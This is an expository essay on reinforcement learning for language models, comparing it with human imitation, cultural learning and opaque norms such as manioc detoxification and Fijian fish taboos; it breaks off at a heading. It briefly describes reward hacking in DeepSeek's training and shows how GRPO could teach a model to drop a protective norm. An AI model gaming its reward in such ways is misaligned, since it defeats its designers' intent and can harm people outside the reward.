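According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard algorithm for RL on verifiable rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek devised. The model writes several answers to the same question, and an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

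advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

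| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success among failures has the strongest effect. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards both kinds of question and draws new ones until every group contains both right and wrong answers. This saves effort, but it can't help with questions the model never gets right. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially rare in fields that the model's earlier training didn't cover.

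GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a word's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a word at 90 per cent can rise all the way to 100 per cent. *DAPO* reports that the model's answers to some questions soon became almost identical, and that raising the upper limit to 28 per cent kept them more varied.

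### The penalty for drifting away

Many recipes subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before RL. This is the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. DeepSeek's version estimates the drift for a piece of text as

*r* − ln *r* − 1

where *r* is the reference model's probability for the text divided by the current model's. If the two agree, *r* is 1 and the drift is zero. If the reference model gave the text a probability of 10 per cent and the current model gives it 20 per cent, *r* is 0.5 and the drift is about 0.19. Training multiplies the drift by a small constant and subtracts the result from the quantity it is trying to increase.

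In RL from human feedback, the penalty lets developers adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. For the model described below, DeepSeek kept a weak penalty, with a constant of 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. This kind of penalty slows the model's departure from its inherited prior but does not limit how far it can go.

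### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, skipping the usual first stage of training on worked solutions. Its researchers suspected that human examples would restrict what the model tried, and they note that people's written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them. They rewarded the resulting model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers or programs that passed their tests, and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, regardless of how it reasoned.

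R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 per cent, the figure DeepSeek first published.) When the researchers generated several answers and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent.

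The model's answers also became much longer. It started to recheck its work and try alternatives, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often as it did so. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. But R1-Zero went without worked solutions only during RL. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek itself explains that this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

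R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this was probably because most of the pretraining text was in those two languages. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, which is easier when it stays in one language. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in the language of the question, for the later model R1, performance fell slightly. RL had therefore weakened a habit of human writing that did not help the model earn reward, though the model still used words from human languages.

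### AlphaProof

DeepSeek left proofs out of its training questions because it had no dependable way to check them. DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as an example in their proposal for an "era of experience". They write that it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker.

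AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million formal statements. A faulty translation could still be useful for practice, because Lean can check a proof of the formal statement even if it doesn't match the original problem. When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them, changing the system itself, before returning to the original. A student might similarly try easier versions of a hard question first.

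At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, earning a silver-medal score. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the result to general-purpose RL and more computation while the model was answering. Former medallists graded the proofs for the company.

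### What a base model can do with more tries

Yue and colleagues asked whether RL adds any ability that the *base model*, the model before RL, lacked. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model gets a problem right only 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 0.92. So a model may be able to solve a problem even if it nearly always fails on a single try.

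In mathematics, programming and problems that include images, models trained with RL did better than their base models when *k* was small. When *k* reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Amount of RL | Solved on a single try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
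|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL almost tripled the model's success rate on a single try, but the model could no longer solve some problems it had occasionally solved before. With enough tries, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. But in a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model did not.

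Yue and colleagues conclude that RL concentrated the model's attempts on solutions it already produced. This fits how GRPO works, because an approach that never appears among the sampled answers can't receive a reward. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not preserve the base model's range. It made little difference to success on a single try and greatly reduced success in 128 tries. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised the score at every value of *k*.

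Lucky guesses are one reason for caution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. In five of six clear cases on the AIME, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Yet one of the two solutions they print as correct contains two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 where its own figures give 905. It used the right method but reached the right answer partly by luck. The programming results are more reliable because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

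The loss of range was also small at first. After 150 steps, three of the six RL algorithms tested on the same 821 problems scored very slightly above the base model at 256 tries, and three scored below it. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. That training lasted 450 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

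### What would count as a new ability?

A base model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it could write anything. Whether RL has added an ability therefore depends on how many tries the model is allowed. In the earlier example of 20 correct choices in a row, a model that gets each choice right 60 per cent of the time would probably fail every one of 1,024 tries. If practice on shorter tasks raised its accuracy to 90 per cent per choice, it would need about eight tries on average. On any practical test this would be a new ability, although the model could already make each choice. Yue and colleagues did not see such a change in their models, but RL could in principle produce one.

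Researchers at Nvidia, by contrast, report in ProRL (2025) that RL enabled a small model to succeed on tasks that the starting model failed however many tries it had. They trained the model for much longer than was usual, on a wide variety of tasks, with a KL penalty and a reference model that they reset from time to time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) treats the question as unsettled, and cites a claim by Yuan and colleagues that language models learn new skills in RL by combining old ones. That would be much like the example of the 20 choices, where familiar steps form a sequence that the base model would hardly ever complete.

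Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to push models past their limits. They gave each model 256 tries at every problem to find out where it began to fail. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solved and ten that were just too hard for it, and followed this with ordinary GRPO. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

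The experiment supports both sides. A model's range can grow in training that is mostly RL, but RL alone did not widen it, as Yue and colleagues had found. The models needed a little social learning before trial and error could extend their range.

Some gains from reinforcement learning may not come from the reward at all. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that certain Qwen models got better at mathematics even when their rewards were random, while models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the Qwen models had already learned. The researchers traced it partly to clipping, which lets common words become more common but holds back rare ones. Training therefore strengthened the Qwen models' existing habits, including reasoning in the form of program code, which happened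 to work well. Much of the research on RL for language models uses Qwen, so a higher score after training is not enough to show that a model learned from its successes. A comparison with random rewards would help to show whether it did.

### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses information theory to argue that RL is a very slow way to learn. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it gets that reward, so it learns less than 0.0001 bits per token.

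The reward provides a full bit on average only if the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time, and to 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Text, by contrast, offers something to learn at every token. In the earlier recipe example, the model gave "stiff" a probability of 20 per cent, so learning that "stiff" was the right word provided about 2.3 bits.

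DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on 5.3 million answers. Marking each one correct or incorrect gave the model at most 5.3 million bits of information, or two-thirds of a megabyte, whereas its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

However, some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in text concerns details such as whether an author wrote "big" or "large", while a reward indicates whether the model's answer worked. A few bits can also make a large difference if the model only has to choose among things it can already do, since 20 bits can pick out one possibility in a million. This would explain how R1-Zero improved so much on so little information, and it fits the view of Yue and colleagues that RL mostly selects from what a model has inherited.

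AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for Ord's argument. It surpassed human players after 4.9 million games, whose results contained at most 4.9 million bits, and it had no human games to select from. But its network also learned from the search's recommendation for every move. The rewards limit how much information a system receives from outside, but it may be able to calculate much more for itself. A model that works with a proof checker is in a similar position, because it can keep each proof the checker accepts and learn from every line.

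### How much training is now RL?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord also uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of using more computation, doing more RL and letting the finished model think for longer before it answers. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking typically takes 10,000 times more RL. He argues that such increases in RL were practical only because developers started from "a very low base", and that further ones will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

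Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated about 210 billion tokens during RL, or 1.4 per cent of the number in its pretraining. Each of those tokens required more computation, because the model had to write the text before it could learn from it, but RL was still a small addition. The leading companies seldom publish enough about newer models to work out RL's share of training. It has probably grown since R1-Zero, but it is unclear by how much.

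### Unsolved problems

A solution to an open problem goes beyond human text almost by definition, but the base model might also find it by recombining what people have written, given enough tries. To credit RL with the discovery, one would need to test whether the base model can solve the same problem with the same amount of computation.

People can also easily mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and the researchers withdrew the claim. The model had been useful for finding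 solutions that people had already published.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems that work in Lean, Aristotle and AxiomProver, have each formalised solutions to open Erdős problems. These proofs have the strongest kind of check, because anyone with the files can rerun the proof checker. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

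In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have found it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University described it as "not written for humans" and thought it would need a lot of rewriting before it could help the field. People were also close to a solution themselves, so the model had their recent work to build on.

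OpenAI used a large swarm of agents on the problem and reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. This is similar to using a very high value of *k*, so the proof is weak evidence of how well the model does on a single try.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had earlier said the model solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Many of the new proofs come with Lean versions that others can check, and OpenAI has promised more.

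Mathematicians have not yet assessed the whole release. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. If so, the results would be much stronger evidence of the model's own ability than the Navier–Stokes proof. However, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

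## How do imitation and reinforcement work together in machines?

A language model that learns from human text and then practises on problems with an automatic check, or verifier, works much like a critical social learner, which copies first and checks afterwards. The resemblance is close under GRPO, because training changes the inherited behaviour if some of the model's answers to a question fail, but not if they all pass.

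The analogy between human learners and language models is weaker once copying has failed. In the model by Enquist and colleagues, a learner's chance of then succeeding alone does not depend on how bad the copy was. But a language model's own attempts come from the same inherited prior that just failed, so trial and error helps least on tasks where that prior is worst.

### Who decides when to copy?

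A critical learner decides case by case whether to go on copying, but developers make that decision for a language model in advance. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages in the training of R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The model first imitated a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, then went through RL. It then had a second round of imitation, which included selected answers that a model had generated and other kinds of writing, followed by a second round of RL. It solved 23 per cent of hard programming problems after the first stage, 30 per cent after the second, 33 per cent after the third and 34 per cent after the fourth.

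DeepSeek kept both methods because RL was more useful for reasoning, while imitation was more useful for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define. As in the theory, trial and error depends on a good test of success. RL with a poor reward can lead to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For questions with no automatic check, DeepSeek rewarded answers that a second model predicted people would prefer. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer seemed to encourage reward hacking.

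Another difference is that a developer can choose whatever mixture of imitation and reinforcement produces the best AI model, whereas nobody sets the share of copiers in Rogers' model. There is therefore no reason to expect training inside one company to end at Rogers' equilibrium. The paradox could still appear among the people who use AI models, or among developers who copy one another's models.

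### An AI that copies everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a population like Rogers'. It simulated 1,000 people in an environment with a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People had a 93 per cent chance of surviving each step if their behaviour suited the environment, and an 85 per cent chance if it didn't. Individual learning worked 66 per cent of the time, less a small penalty, while copying carried no penalty. With individual learning alone, average adaptation, roughly the share of people behaving correctly, was 0.58.

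The AI also learned by copying. At every step, the simulation set its chance of being right to the population's average, and anyone could consult it without penalty. Average adaptation stayed at 0.58, even when the researchers made copying other people less reliable than asking the AI or attached a higher penalty to it. An AI that is right as often as the average person is no better a source than a randomly chosen person, so it gave people another way to get the same information.

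Collins and colleagues then tested several remedies. One made the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning alone. People relied on the AI much less, but average adaptation did not change. Another let people see the AI's answer and then learn for themselves if it failed. This raised adaptation, though by less when the environment changed very quickly. This remedy is critical social learning again, and it assumes that people can tell when the AI's answer has failed.

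With people checking in this way, the researchers varied how often the AI updated its knowledge. Updating it infrequently was harmful, especially when the environment changed quickly, but beyond a certain frequency, updating more often made little difference.

In the remedy closest to RL, the AI could also learn directly from the environment. When this learning took few resources and usually succeeded, the population did much better, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. When it took few resources but often failed, the AI spread its mistakes and the population did worse, unless people checked the answers. RL could therefore let a model provide new knowledge to everyone, but an unreliable reward could lead it to spread errors instead.

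Another simulation assumed that relying on the AI weakens people's own ability to learn. Each use multiplied a person's chance of succeeding alone by 0.9, so seven uses more than halved it. If the AI was the only source to copy, the population ended up worse off than critical learners without this penalty. If people could also learn from each other, at a higher cost, they gradually stopped using the AI and adaptation stayed high. Because the 0.9 is assumed, the simulation shows what such a loss could do but doesn't measure its actual size.

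It is also pessimistic to assume that an AI only matches the average. Copying won the tournament because agents performed the best behaviours they knew, and an average doesn't reflect that selection. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* One learned from people who had just copied, another from people who had just learned individually, and the third from everyone. When people chose their sources at random, average adaptation was 0.578, almost the same as with individual learning alone. When a central program tracked how well each source was doing and chose one for each person, average adaptation rose to 0.926.

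The program had far more information than any real person would, so its result of 0.926 illustrates the value of knowing whom to copy but should not be expected in practice. In an experiment, Bhatt and colleagues also let people answer mathematics questions themselves or hand them over to an AI or another person for a fee. Participants without any help had averaged about 60 per cent. Those who could hand questions over scored 58 per cent, or 61 per cent with suggestions about whom to use. They scored 65 per cent when they were also made to hand over the next question on a topic after getting one wrong. With only 80 participants, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people benefited from the option when they had to decide for themselves when to use it.

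### Copiers of copiers

The AI in these simulations learned from people, but the text that real models train on increasingly includes other models' output. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate if each generation trains on the output of the one before, and that rare content disappears first. This effect is known as *model collapse*.

The simplest cause is sampling. Suppose a word occurs once in a text of 30,000 words, and a program that has learned the word frequencies writes a new text of the same length. The new text has a 37 per cent chance of omitting the word. If it does, and the next program learns only from that text, the word is permanently lost. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) compares this to the loss of skills in a small population.

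A simple word-sequence model in Le's experiments lost four-fifths of its rare words in 12 generations, almost exactly the loss expected from sampling alone. A small pretrained language model with 125 million parameters kept more of them, 59 per cent after ten generations. Each generation started again from the same pretrained model, which could still produce words that had dropped out of the training text. The language model's perplexity on human writing, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, still rose from 47 to 102. When 10 per cent of each generation's training text was new human writing, perplexity levelled off at 68, and with 50 per cent it levelled off at 52.

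Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) responded to the warnings about collapse by pointing out that developers can keep old data. Collapse does not occur if each generation trains on the original human text as well as everything models have written since. Le's word-sequence model also kept all its rare words under this condition, because each generation could learn them again from the original text.

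Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue that training on even a small proportion of model-written text can cause a form of collapse, while Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) object that the field defines collapse in several ways and makes unrealistic assumptions. According to Le, the remedies that work all bring in information from outside the loop, such as human text, a person's selection or an automatic check.

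Keeping old text does not help when the facts have changed. To study this, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had a fixed share of them move between generations. In the results below, 30 per cent of each model's training text was up to date and the previous model wrote the rest. Some generations started from the original pretrained model and others from their predecessor. An "outdated" answer names a city where the person used to live.

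| Share of people who move each generation | Correct, starting again | Outdated, starting again | Correct, continuing | Outdated, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models that continued from their predecessors gave more correct answers at every rate of change, but also more outdated ones as people moved. This is Rogers' problem of outdated copies, occurring in a language model. The experiment used small models and one simple type of fact, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

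Models can improve by training on their own output. AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero did so because game results or correct answers showed which attempts had succeeded. The result depends heavily on which outputs are kept. When Le kept the half of the small language model's output that the model rated most probable, 5 per cent of the rare words survived, compared with 57 per cent for a random half. A verifier selects for correctness instead, but the results of Yue and colleagues suggest that it may not preserve variety either.

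Le also added people to the loop, using a mathematical model. Suppose the effort of finding an answer yourself offsets 30 per cent of the answer's value. If a language model is right more than 70 per cent of the time, people do better by asking it, so fewer of them find things out for themselves. The next language model then has less new knowledge to learn from and is less accurate. If accuracy falls below 70 per cent, people go back to finding things out themselves. Accuracy therefore settles at 70 per cent, and people are no better off than they were without the language model.

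This result depends on everyone having the same costs. When Le let costs vary around the same average, the people who learned most easily kept learning and the others benefited from asking. The average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a language model. With equal costs, the average payoff was 0.93 if people could check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and look for themselves when it was wrong. Le has not tested these predictions on real users.

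### Copying a better model

Developers often train one model on another's answers, which they call *distillation*. DeepSeek compared distillation with RL, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science. Another learned to imitate 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1, and had no RL of its own. The table gives the share of questions each version answered correctly on a single try.

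| Test | 32-billion model, own RL | 32-billion model, copying R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Copying gave better results on every test, and training the small model this way took much less computation. One reason is that the exploring had already been done during R1's training. As in the copying tournament, the copier learned from behaviour that another learner had already selected. The comparison also favours copying because it leaves out the computation used to train R1.

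The small model and all the others that DeepSeek trained this way scored below their teacher on every test. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more RL. As with Ehn and Laland's axes, a company that can copy a rival's model has less reason to pay for its own exploration, though it can't take the lead by copying alone.

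Another weakness of ordinary distillation is that the student learns from the teacher's solutions, which may not show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In their method, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher then gives the probability it would have assigned to each possible next word at every point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore practises on its own attempts, as in RL, but gets a correction at every word instead of a single pass or fail at the end.

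The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that on-policy distillation gave an eight-billion-parameter model better results than RL in about a tenth of the computing time. Distillation also increased the share of problems the model could solve within 64 tries, which RL did not. On-policy distillation mixes individual learning with learning from others, because the student makes its own attempts but its corrections come from another model's judgement rather than from the results. If the teacher is wrong, the student learns the mistake, so a verifier is still needed to correct the teacher.

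### Learning when to copy

In all these methods, developers decide when a model copies. An agent can also learn when to copy, as people seemed to do in the experiments by Schultner and colleagues. In *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The agents could learn by trial and error, copy whoever had just earned the most, or copy the majority.

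Copying the top earner worked best when rewards were predictable, and it helped populations adapt quickly after a change. When rewards varied a lot, it often failed because the top earner might only have been lucky. If 95 agents choose the worse option and five choose the better one, the highest reward may well go to one of the 95. Populations that copied the majority adapted more slowly after a change, but were much less sensitive to luck.

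The most successful agents switched between trial and error, copying the top earner, and copying the majority. After a change, they learned by trial and error. They then copied the top earner if rewards were predictable and continued with trial and error if not. Once the majority had adopted the option with the best average reward, they copied the majority. Yaman and colleagues wrote this rule by hand, and an evolutionary search over possible rules found the same one. Agents that learned from reward when to switch also did well in competition with other types.

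The hand-written rule failed when the environment changed gradually, because no single change was large enough for the agents to detect. The agents also had the unrealistic advantage of seeing everyone's choices and rewards.

Ndousse and colleagues (2021) gave agents no ready-made option to copy. The agents had to visit goals in a grid world in an unknown order, with a penalty for mistakes, while experts who knew the order moved around the same world. Agents trained with ordinary RL mostly failed to make use of the experts, even though copying them would have earned more reward. When the researchers also trained agents to predict what they would see next, the agents began to follow the experts, and could then use new experts to find their way in unfamiliar worlds.

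Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind used a similar task in a three-dimensional world. The expert disappeared partway through, so an agent had to remember the route and repeat it alone. The agents learned to do this without recordings of people, and could then follow a human player they had never encountered. To learn this, they needed a memory, an expert who came and went, training that drew their attention to the expert, and a wide variety of worlds.

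When the variety of worlds was limited, the agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember what it had done, and eventually to work out the order themselves by trying different goals. At that point they depended much less on the expert. They could experiment because a wrong guess lost them only a few points and they could tell at once from the reward that it was wrong.

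## Would a reward learner discard norms whose purpose it cannot see?

DeepMind's agents could learn to do without an expert because they could see every mistake immediately in their rewards. Many human rules, by contrast, guard against harm that comes years later, or so rarely that most people never see it. An *opaque norm* is a rule that benefits its followers for reasons they cannot see. They feel the burden of following it every day, so a learner guided only by its own rewards might well drop it.

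### Manioc and poisonous fish

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that many people in the tropics live on. Its "bitter" varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that release cyanide and so keep insects away. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. According to the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, which reprints long passages from Henrich's book, detoxifying manioc takes about a quarter of their day.

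Simply boiling the roots would reduce the bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea, but enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysed legs after years of meals. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the process is meant to remove the bitterness. She drops the steps that don't affect the taste and has more time for her children. Her family falls ill years later, when nobody is likely to blame the cooking. She can't learn of the danger from her neighbours either, because they use the traditional method and stay healthy.

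*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) measured how much opaque food taboos might help people in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some large fish accumulate ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic organisms and become more concentrated up the food chain. They can harm a fetus and reach a baby through breast milk. Villagers normally eat moray eels, barracuda, rock cod, sharks and sea turtles, but over 87 per cent of the women said each of these was taboo during pregnancy. Most women kept the taboos on the three most toxic kinds while breastfeeding.

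| Period of a woman's life | Fish poisonings per 100 women per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 | – |
| Pregnancy | 4.3 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 | 61% |

Henrich and Henrich put the reduction at 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. The pregnancy figure apparently covers the last 28 weeks, which leaves out the early months when nausea puts many women off all fish.

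The rates come from interviews in which 75 women recalled 269 pregnancies. Nearly all the women followed the main taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who broke them, and something else may have lowered the rates. Loss of appetite probably doesn't explain the breastfeeding figure, though, because women reported craving fish while breastfeeding.

Even if the taboos explain the whole difference, a woman could hardly discover their value for herself. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. At the rates in the table, the taboos would prevent about 0.27 poisonings per woman over a lifetime. Fewer than 5 per cent said they had learned anything about the taboos from experience. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter mentioned "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine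 and childbirth.

### Copying needless steps

People can preserve a practice they don't understand by copying all of it, including the parts that seem pointless. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees in Uganda with 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door in the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The box was either opaque or clear, and the clear one showed that the first step achieved nothing. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the top hole.

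| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't tell it was useless, and mostly left it out once they had seen inside the box. The children kept doing it, even though the experimenter had left the room and had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward.

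Psychologists call copying useless steps *over-imitation*, and *'Over-imitation'*, by Höhl, Keupp and colleagues, lists 54 published studies of it. People may copy a useless step because they mistakenly think it does something, or for social reasons, such as following a norm or getting on with the demonstrator. *A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* argues that neither explanation is enough alone. In an earlier experiment, three-year-olds left out useless actions when the demonstrator said "Oops" after them, so children do not copy everything, though they may copy whatever looks deliberate.

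The chimpanzees' approach was more efficient because they could see everything that mattered in the clear box. The same approach would be dangerous with manioc, where a cook can taste that the bitterness has gone but can't taste the remaining cyanide. She would drop the last steps because she wrongly thought she knew what they did.

### Harm that is too rare to notice

Trial and error can mislead a learner even when the harm is immediate. Suppose a norm lowers reward by 0.2 points per round but averts a one-in-1,000 chance, each round, of losing 500 points. Without the norm, the expected loss is 0.5 points per round, so the norm is worth keeping. But a learner who drops it for 100 rounds has a 90 per cent chance (0.999<sup>100</sup>) of seeing no harm at all. In that case, the learner ends up 20 points better off and has no reason from experience to restore the norm.

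| Rounds without the norm | Chance of seeing no harm | Points saved if there is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 2 |
| 100 | 90% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 600 |

A language model may get millions of attempts, whereas no person has 3,000 pregnancies. If R1-Zero had faced this risk in each of its 5.3 million answers and always ignored the norm, it would have incurred the loss about 5,300 times. The rarity of a loss therefore need not, by itself, mislead a model trained on this scale.

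However, the training algorithm must also account for the size of the loss, and standard GRPO doesn't. Suppose a model writes eight answers, four that follow the norm and four that break it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the answers that follow the norm score −0.2 and those that break it score 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1. In about one group in 250, one violation loses 500 points. That answer gets an advantage of about −2.65, and it would get about the same if the loss were 50,000. The other three violations get a small positive advantage. The model would therefore learn to drop the norm, although keeping it gives more reward on average. An algorithm that preserved the size of the loss could learn to keep the norm, given enough attempts.

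Both cases assume that the loss affects the reward. If the harm comes after an attempt has ended, or falls on someone whose losses don't affect the reward, a learner could make any number of attempts without discovering the harm.

### How much do people understand?

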